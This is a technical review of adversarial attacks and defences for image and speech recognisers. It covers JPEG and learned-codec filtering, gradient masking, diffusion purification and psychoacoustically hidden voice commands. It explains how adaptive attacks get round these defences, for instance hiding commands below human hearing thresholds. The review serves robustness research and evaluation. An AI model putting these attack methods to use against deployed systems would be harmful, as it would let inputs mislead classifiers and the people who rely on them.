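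If the defender draws a new random setting for each input, the gradient for one setting may be useless for the next. The attacker instead averages the gradient over many random settings to find a perturbation that works on average, a technique called expectation over transformation. Although SHIELD has four choices for each of more than a thousand blocks, the attacker can estimate the average from a sample of the possible combinations.

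*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined the preprocessing methods of Guo and colleagues, using the straight-through method to attack JPEG compression and adding averaging for the randomised methods. The attack reduced accuracy under the strongest defence to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class every time. The perturbation had a root-mean-square size of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels. (The paper's text gives 0.05, but the 0.005 in its table fits the stated relative size of 1%.) These methods had worked only against attackers who did not account for their randomness or for the difficulty of differentiating them.

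### Shin and Song's attack through JPEG

Shin and Song ran the most detailed early test of plain JPEG. They used a trained ResNet-50 and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Compression reduced accuracy even without an attack, from 70.7% on uncompressed images to 66.3% at quality 75, 64.7% at quality 50 and 60.2% at quality 25, the strongest setting.

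For the targeted attack, they gave each image a fixed wrong class, 500 places further down the list of 1,000, and ran ten steps of iterative FGSM. They used the cubic curve to compute the attack but a real JPEG encoder to test it. At a budget of 7/255, the share of images that reached the chosen class was:

| Attack optimised against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 | Mean L2 size |
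|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3.89 |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% | 4.11 |
| All four at once | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% | 4.41 |

An attacker who ignored the compression reached the target for one image in 1,000 at quality 25, while one who optimised against all four settings reached it for 691. The important result is this rise from 0.1% to 69.1%. The 691-fold improvement that Shin and Song describe means little, because one more success for the first attacker would have halved it.

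In the same comparison at 9/255, the figure rises from 0.3% to 82.9%. The paper's text gives 89.2% instead of 82.9%, apparently because two digits were swapped.

An attack optimised for one quality factor transfers poorly to others, as the middle row of the table shows. The perturbation optimised for quality 25 succeeded on only 1.3% of images without compression. A perturbation optimised for quality 75 at 9/255 succeeded on 94.6% of images at quality 75, 6.0% at quality 50 and 0.7% at quality 25.

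Whether a perturbation changes the decoded image depends on where the rounding boundaries lie, and these move with the JPEG quality setting. At quality 50, coefficient (0,3) has a step of 16 and a boundary at 8, so raising it from 7 to 9 changes the decoded value from 0 to 16. At quality 25 the step is 32, and both values round to 0. At quality 75 the step is 8, and both round to 8.

To avoid this, Shin and Song compute a gradient for each of the four settings and combine them. In the untargeted version, a setting with loss Lᵢ gets the weight

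1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)

so the settings at which the attack is doing worst get the most attention. The combined attack did better at quality 25 than the attack designed for that setting alone, 69.1% against 64.5%. A specialised attack ought to be at least as good. Ten steps were probably too few for it to find the best perturbation, which suggests that both figures understate what an attacker can do.

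Untargeted attacks need smaller perturbations. At 3/255, the ordinary attack left 30.4% of images correctly classified at JPEG quality 50. An attack optimised through JPEG at quality 50 reduced this to 0.6%, but 45.9% of the same attacked images were still correctly classified at quality 25. The combined attack left 4.6% correctly classified at quality 50 and 10.6% at quality 25.

The tests used only quality factors that the attacker had optimised against, so they don't show how well the combined attack would do at others, such as 35. That matters for the proposal to switch to a new set of quality factors, although an attacker could respond by averaging over the full range.

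The near-zero accuracy that Räber and colleagues measured behind JPEG in 2025 agrees with the main result.

### The size of the perturbation and its visibility

Getting through JPEG increased the mean L2 size of the targeted perturbation by only 13%, from 3.89 to 4.41, with the limit on the change to any single pixel value still at 7/255. That is a rise from 2.6 to 2.9 grey levels in the root-mean-square change across all the values in an image.

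The norms don't show which frequencies the attack used. JPEG preserves broad patterns better than fine ones, so a perturbation optimised to survive it will probably shift towards frequencies that people see well. It could then become more visible at almost the same L2 size. Shin and Song did not test this.

As a rough comparison, the pooled thresholds calculated earlier imply that a perturbation shaped to the visibility thresholds becomes just detectable on a plain background at a root-mean-square change of about 0.8 grey levels. The attack through JPEG, at 2.9 grey levels, would probably show in a clear sky, and the ordinary attack, at 2.6, might too. Either might go unnoticed in foliage.

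### SHIELD against an attacker who knows about it

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), a team that included several of SHIELD's designers, attacked the system with full knowledge of it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Neither the rounding nor the majority vote has a useful gradient, so they replaced the rounding with Shin and Song's curve and the vote with the average of the four networks' outputs. To handle the random quality factors, they compressed the whole image at each of the factors 20, 40, 60 and 80 and averaged those results as well. Each step of the attack thus combined 16 pairs of a network and a quality factor.

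A 20-step PGD attack on SHIELD, with a budget of 16/255, targeted the class that the system ranked least likely for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. SHIELD classified 17 of the images correctly and assigned 643 to the target class.

The drop from 65.63% in the original evaluation to 1.7% is due to both the attacker's greater knowledge and a budget four times as large, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It does refute the idea that the randomness would be too complicated to attack, since averaging over four uniform settings was enough, without reproducing the mixture of qualities within an image.

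Cornelius and colleagues also made SHIELD less vulnerable by training four networks from scratch. SHIELD's original four had all started from the same trained network and remained similar, so a perturbation that fooled one tended to fool the rest. With the new networks, the cosine similarity between weights fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and the attack reached its target for 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%.

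This is a modest gain against targeted attacks. An image that misses the target class can still be assigned to another wrong class, and 20 steps is a short attack. The gain comes from making the networks more different from each other, with the perceptual filter unchanged.

The perturbations in two of their example images have the same L-infinity size, 16/255. The one in a photograph of the Alps is easy to see, but the one in a photograph of a koala is not, even though its L2 size is larger. Masking by the koala's fur could explain this.

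### Whether Feature Distillation's own test was strong enough

Unlike most of the early defenders, Liu and colleagues did test their method against an attacker who knew about it. They ran BPDA for 100 steps on an Inception network:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
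| Feature Distillation, steps of 20 and 30 | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, steps of 40 and 60 | 76% | 42% |
| Feature Distillation, steps of 60 and 90 | 74% | 60% |

No setting in the table achieves both of the results given in the abstract, which are about 60% accuracy against this attack and a loss of about 1% on clean images. Accuracy under attack is 10% at the setting that loses one point on clean images, and it reaches 60% only at a setting that loses four.

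A better attack would probably lower the 60% accuracy. The test description gives no budget, so the figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed, and warns that BPDA often takes more steps than an ordinary attack. Its ImageNet attacks were targeted, and Liu and colleagues, who reused its code, do not say whether theirs were too. If they were, an untargeted attack would probably lower accuracy further. If they again used 100 images, sampling error alone could shift the 60% by about ten points either way.

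A more basic problem is that the straight-through method assumes the filter's output is close to its input. This is much less true with steps of 60 and 90 than with steps of 20 and 30, so the larger steps may have weakened the attack, and part of the rise from 10% to 60% could be gradient masking.

The results for plain JPEG suggest the same conclusion. BPDA left 34% accuracy at quality 20, whereas Shin and Song, using a surrogate that approximates the rounding, reduced accuracy to 12.9% at quality 25 with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The comparison is not conclusive, because the networks differ and the budgets may too.

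*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests checks that would help settle the matter. With an unlimited budget, any working attack should reduce accuracy to zero, and a larger budget should never make it less successful. Liu and colleagues report only one figure for each defence, so their table cannot show whether accuracy would fall to zero. A fair retest would state a budget, try both surrogates and run each attack until the loss stopped rising.

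Even if the 60% figure held up, it would be weak evidence for perceptual filtering. With a quantisation step of 60, rounding can change coefficient (0,3) by up to 30, nearly eight times its visibility threshold on the display in the worked example. Any robustness at that setting would come from discarding much that people can see.

### When the perturbation comes after compression

In all of these attacks, the attacker changes the image, the defender compresses it, and then the network classifies the result. Other orders are possible, but they are different threat models.

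In the two-pass version of Feature Distillation, the attacker perturbs a photograph that the camera has already quantized, so every coefficient starts in the middle of its rounding interval. Liu and colleagues did not test this version against BPDA, and its 91% average comes only from attacks not designed to account for the defence.

With quantisation steps of 20, small changes are guaranteed to vanish only if they are at most 1.25 grey levels per pixel. In the tuning experiments, the one-step attack FGSM changed pixel values by 0.008, or about 2 grey levels, which is outside the guarantee. The filter still worked because FGSM spreads its changes over all frequencies, so a change of 2 grey levels in every pixel moves a typical coefficient by only about 2, far short of the 10 needed to cross a rounding boundary.

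An attacker who knows the table can concentrate on one pattern. Raising or lowering every pixel in a block by 2 grey levels, according to the sign of the (0,3) pattern, changes that coefficient by 14.5. This crosses the boundary, so the decoded coefficient moves by a full step of 20. Quantization wouldn't remove such changes, but whether they would be enough to mislead the network is untested.

The defender has no such advantage with most photographs, even though nearly all of them have been JPEG files at some point. Dziugaite and colleagues, for example, shrank and cropped the ImageNet images before attacking them. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and shifts the block boundaries, so the coefficients are no longer multiples of the original quantisation steps.

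The attacker may also act after the last compression, for example when a service compresses and stores every upload and someone alters the decoded pixels on their way to the network. JPEG then doesn't filter the perturbation, and the attacker can use ordinary PGD without a surrogate gradient, because there is no rounding between the perturbation and the network. Such an experiment can show whether compressed photographs are easier or harder to attack than uncompressed ones, for instance because they have lost detail that the network relied on. Its robust accuracy isn't comparable with Shin and Song's figures, which measure how well JPEG removes a perturbation.

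## Learned compression and eye-inspired preprocessing under adaptive attack

JPEG applies the same cosine patterns and rounding table to every photograph. A learned codec replaces them with neural networks trained on many images, and its designers can train it to produce pictures people like. It might therefore make a better perceptual filter than JPEG. In 2025, a group at ETH Zürich recommended such codecs as a defence and then attacked them.

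### Low distortion and realism

A learned codec compresses and rebuilds an image in four stages:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of numbers, called the latent representation.
2. The codec rounds these numbers.
3. A probability model estimates how likely each rounded number is, so that common ones take little storage. This stage loses nothing.
4. A decoder network rebuilds the image from the rounded numbers.

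The designers train the networks together to minimise

L = rate + λ · D − β · R

where the rate is the storage needed, D is distortion and R is realism. Distortion is the average difference between each rebuilt image and its own original, for example the squared pixel error. Realism compares whole collections of images: R = −d(p_X̂, p_X), where d measures how far the distribution of rebuilt images lies from that of natural ones. A picture can therefore look realistic without matching its original.

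Suppose the compressed file no longer records whether a pixel in a patch of gravel was 100 or 140, and both are equally likely. A codec trained only for low distortion outputs 120, which is always off by 20, for a mean squared error of 400. If it does this everywhere, the gravel turns into smooth grey. A realistic codec picks 100 or 140. It is right half the time and off by 40 otherwise, so the mean squared error doubles to 800, but the patch still looks like gravel. Räber and colleagues cite a proof by Blau and Michaeli that some conflict between low distortion and realism is unavoidable.

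ELIC and Hyperprior are codecs trained for low distortion. HiFiC builds on Hyperprior and adds a second network trained to distinguish reconstructed images from real photographs, which trains the decoder to synthesize plausible texture. Two newer codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable parameter, β, that lets a user change the realism without retraining.

### The first results

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, put JPEG at quality 25, ELIC or HiFiC in front of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The attack was ten steps of iterative FGSM, which at a budget of 8/255 gave these accuracies:

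| Filter | ResNet-50, attack ignores filter | ResNet-50, attack through filter | ViT, attack ignores filter | ViT, attack through filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | – | 0.6% | – |
| JPEG | 98.5% | 21.0% | 56.5% | 4.1% |
| ELIC | 98.1% | 29.3% | 96.8% | 19.6% |
| HiFiC | 96.2% | 20.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |

The abstract of the April 2025 paper describes the learned codecs as having "substantial effectiveness" even against an attacker who has access to them. That description is too strong for accuracies between 8% and 29% on ten easy classes after only ten attack steps. ELIC did better than JPEG on both networks, but HiFiC did slightly worse than JPEG on ResNet-50. JPEG also compressed the images much less, using 0.78 bits per pixel compared with about 0.15 for the learned codecs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

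Accuracy falls further when the attack accounts for the filter than when it ignores it. Shin and Song found the same drop for JPEG, and it recurs in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that read pages as images. On 60 pages, attackers who knew about the filter lowered accuracy with JPEG from 40.0% to 8.3%.

### Compressing an image many times

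*Human Aligned Compression* reports its most striking results for images compressed several times in a row. Even though the attacker computed gradients through every pass, ResNet-50's accuracy with JPEG, with perturbations limited to 8/255, rose from 21.1% after one pass to 75.4% after three, 92.7% after five and 98.9% after twenty. Seven passes through ELIC or HiFiC gave about 40%.

The JPEG figures are doubtful because passes after the first change the image little, so they seem unlikely to stop nearly every attack. After one pass, every coefficient already lies at or near a multiple of its quantization step, and another pass with the same settings has little effect. Accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

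The extra passes do affect the gradient, however. Each pass multiplies a coefficient's gradient by the slope of Shin and Song's curve, which is only 0.0075 for a coefficient 0.05 of a step away from a multiple. Shrinking all the gradients equally would not affect PGD or iterative FGSM, which use only the gradient's sign, but the slopes differ enormously between coefficients. After several passes, the few coefficients that lie further from a multiple probably determine the direction of the attack, whether or not they matter to the classifier.

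Räber and colleagues returned to the question in *Keep It Real*, first posted in August 2025. They varied the number of JPEG passes in the defence and, separately, the number through which the attacker computed the gradient. With PGD at 8/255 on ImageNet, accuracy was:

| JPEG passes in the defence | JPEG passes in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
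| 50 | 50 | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 69.9% | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 69.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 71.5% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 25 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

An attack that treated the fifty-pass defence as a single pass reduced accuracy to 7.1%. In the last row, the network had no defence at all, yet an attack that used gradients through 25 passes still failed almost completely. Such gradients are useless against any target, so the high accuracies in the April paper came from gradient masking. The extra 49 passes can add at most 1.6 points of real robustness, and they lower accuracy on unattacked images by as much.

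Repeated compression with CRDR brought modest gains under weaker attacks, but the best attack again computed its gradient through fewer compression passes than the defence used.

### Five attacks on learned codecs

Räber and colleagues then attacked single-pass codecs on ImageNet in five main ways, all with an l-infinity budget:

- The first attack ignores the codec and uses only the classifier's gradient.
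- White-box PGD uses gradients computed through the codec itself.
- The straight-through attack, already familiar from JPEG, leaves the codec out of the gradient calculation only.
- The surrogate attack runs the real codec forwards but takes its gradient from a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained for 20 epochs to imitate the codec's output on clean and noisy images.
- The attack on the codec disregards the classifier and maximises the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

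The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 in per cent at 8/255:

| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | White-box PGD | Straight-through | U-Net surrogate | Attack on the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 0.24 | 64.8 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 0.02 | 78.7 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 9.0 | 27.2 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 8.0 | 55.4 |
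| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 49.4 | 12.2 | – | – | – |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 57.4 | 22.0 | – | – | – |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 37.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 50.8 | 26.6 | 49.4 |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD did not lower its accuracy at all, but an attack that ignored the codec lowered it to 27.2%. Knowing more about a defence cannot make it harder to attack, so white-box PGD must have failed because of masked gradients rather than robustness.

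Two further checks suggested that the attack was failing because of the codec's gradients. At 16/255, where any working attack should succeed, 400 steps of white-box PGD still left 77.8% accuracy. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with a random vector, accuracy was 76.6%, so the true gradient was no more useful than noise. Once the U-Net supplied a usable gradient, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

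The surrogate attack succeeded against JPEG because it ran for more steps. It ran for 100, while white-box PGD ran for ten in this table. With 400 steps, white-box PGD also reduced accuracy with JPEG preprocessing to 0.02%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several filters on clean images and found that JPEG and simple blurs stay close to the input, as the straight-through method assumes, while diffusion-based purifiers make larger, structured changes. CRDR at high realism also invents texture, which probably explains why accuracy under the straight-through attack was 50.8% at that setting but only 10.0% with JPEG. A defender who ran only that attack would have greatly overestimated CRDR's robustness.

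Attacking the codec alone mostly failed, because the classifier can still correctly label a badly reconstructed image. But a learned codec also gives attackers a new target. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes perturbations that ruin a codec's reconstructions or increase its file sizes. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation of one defence against these attacks left the defence out of the attacker's gradient, a common flaw in tests of adversarial defences.

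### How far realism explains the results

A sixth attack exploits the adjustable realism of CRDR and MRIC. The attacker computes the gradient at whichever realism setting gives the best attack, even if the defender uses another. This lowered accuracy to 21.2% for CRDR at high realism and 21.1% for MRIC, the lowest figures for either in the ten-step tests at 8/255.

Räber and colleagues conclude from these results that realism itself makes a codec hard to attack. They suggest that a realistic codec keeps images within the range the classifier learned from, and that the detail the codec invents obscures the perturbation.

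The best evidence comes from changing β, which controls realism, within a single codec. Raising realism increased accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 21.2% for CRDR and from 12.2% to 21.1% for MRIC. Part of CRDR's gain is unrelated to the attacks, because at low realism it also degrades unattacked images, on which accuracy is only 46.0%.

Longer attacks lower all of these figures. Räber and colleagues ran white-box PGD on CRDR for up to 400 steps, using 5,000 images:

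| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism still helps under the longer attack. At 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 31% of its unattacked level at high realism and 17% at low realism. At 8/255, it was 10% and 3% of that level. Realism therefore does more than repair the damage that compression does to clean images. But little robustness remains at 8/255, where accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. These runs also did not compute the gradient at a different realism setting, a technique that had lowered accuracy by about three points in the ten-step test.

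Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage. They plotted the loss around attacked images and measured how much it varied. The standard deviation was 0.334 with CRDR at low realism and 0.316 at high realism, so realism did not make the loss surface rougher. But the standard deviation was only 0.054 for the classifier alone, so both versions of the codec made the surface about six times as rough. Some of the remaining 6.5% may therefore still be due to masking.

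Comparisons between different codecs support the claim less well. Hyperprior and HiFiC are the low- and high-realism versions of one design, but the Hyperprior setting in the test barely altered the images. It lowered clean accuracy by about two points, while HiFiC lowered it by nineteen. HiFiC may simply have removed more of the perturbation along with other image detail. ELIC was not trained for realism, yet at 4/255 the best attack left it with 16.4% accuracy, compared with 11.8% for HiFiC.

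Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Accuracy fell in every case, by 1.4 to 2.7 points without an attack and by 5.1 to 7.8 points at 8/255, where the best model dropped from 51.1% to 46.0%. If the codec removed perturbations, it should have helped these models under attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression discards features the models rely on, or that the models have become too specialised in clean images and PGD noise. A developer who can use a robustly trained model therefore has no reason to add CRDR. With CRDR, all eleven models still kept at least 32% accuracy at 8/255, although the published table omits the number of attack steps.

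Realism may also affect what viewers notice. Attacks through CRDR changed mainly the edges of objects and could not easily spread noise evenly over the image. Edges mask noise better than a clear sky does, so the codec may push an attacker towards places where people are less likely to see the change. The attack can also alter the texture that the decoder adds while the result still looks natural, so seeing the decoded image would give users little warning. Räber and colleagues based these observations on example images and did not test viewers.

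### The comparison with diffusion purification

Diffusion purification takes the idea of a realistic reconstruction further, but requires much more computation. The defender adds random noise to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images, then removes the noise in many small steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether the attacks in earlier evaluations suited such defences, and proposed an improved purifier.

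At a perturbation limit of 4/255 and ten attack steps, Räber and colleagues list 42.2% accuracy for Lee and Kim's purifier, 38.7% for an earlier one by Nie and colleagues, and 35.9% for the codec CRDR. They describe CRDR as comparably robust and say it needs far less computation. Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.

CRDR and the purifiers do differ in how much compute they need, but ten attack steps are too few to compare their robustness. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy is only 19.2% at this budget, and the comparison doesn't include 400-step results for the purifiers.

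Räber and colleagues also attacked a weakened version of Lee and Kim's purifier for 100 steps at 8/255, averaging over its randomness. They used only 64 images because the attack took two high-end processors two days. Average accuracy was about 19.9% after allowing for ordinary mistakes. They describe this as only slightly higher than CRDR's accuracy, but they report 8.9% for CRDR at the same budget and number of steps. Because the purifier is random, an image can be classified correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. The two defenses are much closer if an image counts as correct only when it is never misclassified. Just 14.1% of the 64 images met that standard, or about 10% with the same allowance for ordinary mistakes.

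Work on diffusion purifiers gives reason to doubt that realism was protecting them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices as well as its weights. It concluded that purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists two purifiers whose accuracy falls from 86% and 88% on clean inputs to 16.8% and 5.0% under a deterministic attack. A real attacker would not normally know the random choices, so these figures show where the robustness comes from but do not predict how a deployed purifier would perform.

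An attack in Kassis's *DiffBreak* uses low-frequency perturbations and needs no such knowledge. The paper also corrected errors in how earlier evaluations computed gradients through diffusion purifiers. In CIFAR-10 tests reported by *TARO* (2026), the attack reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. It limits perturbations with perceptual measures such as LPIPS instead of a fixed pixel budget, so this figure is not comparable with results at 8/255. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which was much more robust to the same attack.

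Räber and colleagues suggest that a codec with perfect realism would be an ideal defence because its output would always be a natural image. But a natural-looking image can still belong to the wrong class, and diffusion purifiers already produce very natural-looking images. CRDR involves no randomness, so the explanation for diffusion purifiers does not apply to it, and realism may well account for part of its remaining accuracy.

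### A classifier modelled on eye movements

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) draws on a different part of human vision: microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements that the eyes make even when people fix their gaze on something. These movements span about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The eye resolves about 1 arcminute at the centre of gaze, so even the smallest microsaccades shift the image by more than the finest detail it can resolve. The usual explanation is that they keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust, because the brain judges an object from many slightly different views.

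Their classifier imitates this in two parts. It first makes copies of a 32 by 32 image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, randomly shifts each by up to 3 pixels, adds noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. The network receives all the copies at once. Unlike JPEG, this preprocessing uses no visibility thresholds and does not aim to discard what people can't see.

The second part asks many layers of the network for a classification, since an attack on the final layer often leaves earlier layers unconvinced. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

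1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer dominates merely by using large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class wins because of one outlying layer.
3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score, and choose the class that does best.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their model, without adversarial training, had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, designed for random defences. The leading adversarially trained models at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that perturbations computed against their model often looked like the target class to people, and took this as a sign of robustness.

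Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. The loss plots were full of spikes, which largely disappeared when the researchers fixed or averaged out the defense's random changes.

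CrossMax hid the gradient as well. The third-highest score can come from a different layer after every small change to the image, so an attacker is always chasing a moving target. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' scores, and then tested them on the real one. They trained the models with the published code and added one improvement at a time:

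| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result with a second attack added | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so each could be off by several points, but errors of that size are far too small to make the original claim correct. Every technique in the table was already known. The 72% on CIFAR-10 came from a larger combination of three models, which Zhang and colleagues could not test because its developers had not released it.

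The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. It ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and applied the perturbation limit in each round relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that perturbations could grow to 160/255, and reproduced a clearly visible one of 83/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table are from their corrected version. To prevent a repeat, they saved the finished adversarial images and evaluated them with a separate program.

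With the budget enforced, Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model, a result he calls preliminary. He also objected, more basically, to counting every changed answer as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the model within the 8/255 budget and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain.

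If people no longer see a house, the perturbation has changed the image's meaning and is not adversarial in the usual sense. Robust accuracy would then understate how well the model agrees with people. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers cannot show how often this happens. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues published clearly resembled the wrong class, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, while others had no recognisable form.

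## Speech recognition that discards what people cannot hear

A perceptual filter is supposed to force attackers to make changes that people can perceive. Speech recognition allows a fairly direct test of this. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a recogniser around a model of hearing, attacked it with full knowledge of the filter, and then asked people to listen to the results.

### Thresholds in quiet and under masking

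Engineers measure the level of a sound in decibels (dB), and 10 dB more means ten times the energy. In a silent room, people hear best at around 3 to 4 kilohertz (kHz) and need more energy at lower and higher frequencies. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, approximate this threshold in quiet, for a frequency f in kHz, as

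3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · exp(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

which gives 23 dB at 0.1 kHz, 3 dB at 1 kHz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz.

A loud tone raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, masking quieter sounds there. The model measures the distance between frequencies on the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands. A 60 dB tone at 1 kHz raises the threshold to about 52 dB at its own frequency, 32 dB one Bark higher (about 1,165 Hz) and 25 dB one Bark lower (about 850 Hz). Masking spreads further upward as the tone gets louder, so an 80 dB tone at the same frequency raises the threshold at 1,165 Hz to 59 dB. For each short stretch of a recording, the model adds the energies of the threshold in quiet and the thresholds from all the strong tones. A loud sound also masks quieter ones for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it ends.

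A sound file does not specify the playback volume, just as an image file does not specify the viewing distance. Qin and colleagues assume that the loudest component plays at 96 dB. This is a cautious assumption for an attacker, because 96 dB is loud and turning the volume down only makes faint components harder to hear.

### Commands hidden below the thresholds

MP3 compression uses hearing thresholds to discard sounds people cannot hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of threshold to limit adversarial noise. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, with full knowledge of the model. At every step, the attack multiplies the gradient for each moment and frequency by a scaling factor. This factor shrinks as the noise there approaches the hearing threshold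 and is zero once the noise exceeds it. A setting, λ, lets the noise exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

The usual measure of success is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct text. Here the "correct" text is the attacker's command, so a low rate means a successful attack. Added words can push it above 100%. After 1,000 steps on 72 speech recordings, the rates were:

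| Allowance above the hearing threshold (λ) | Word error rate against the attacker's command |
|---|---|
| No threshold used | 1.79% |
| 40 dB | 5.00% |
| 30 dB | 7.50% |
| 10 dB | 76.96% |
| 0 dB | 128.93% |

Hiding the noise therefore took many steps. With up to 5,000, the attack succeeded far more often, and even when no noise was allowed above the hearing thresholds, it failed on at most 9 of 100 recordings. But some noise still exceeded the thresholds, because changing one frequency also changes its neighbours.

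In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners transcribed the recordings. Their error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the attacked versions, and none of them made out the hidden command. When 27 other listeners compared versions side by side, they usually rated the original higher, so the noise was often audible.

Qin and colleagues hid their perturbations better. Their attack on Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence and then minimises

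ℓ + α · (average amount by which the noise exceeds the masking threshold)

where ℓ measures how far the transcription is from the target. The attack raises the weight α whenever it is succeeding and lowers it when it fails. All 1,000 attempts produced the exact target sentence.

They then ran three listening experiments and compared their results with an older attack that limits only the largest change to the waveform:

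| Question | Clean recording | Hidden attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is the original? (chose the clean one) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Someone who hears only the attacked recording will almost certainly notice nothing. People who could compare it with the original did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

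When Qin and colleagues also required the attack to work through simulated room echoes, it succeeded about half the time, and listeners could usually hear the perturbation. They reported noise in 83% of the attacked recordings, compared with 6% of the clean ones.

### From MP3 compression to a retrained recogniser

If attackers hide perturbations below the hearing threshold, a defender can remove all sound below it. *ADAGIO* (2018) extended compression defenses from images to audio, letting users run attacked recordings through MP3 or a telephone codec. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) lists several other proposals to use MP3 this way.

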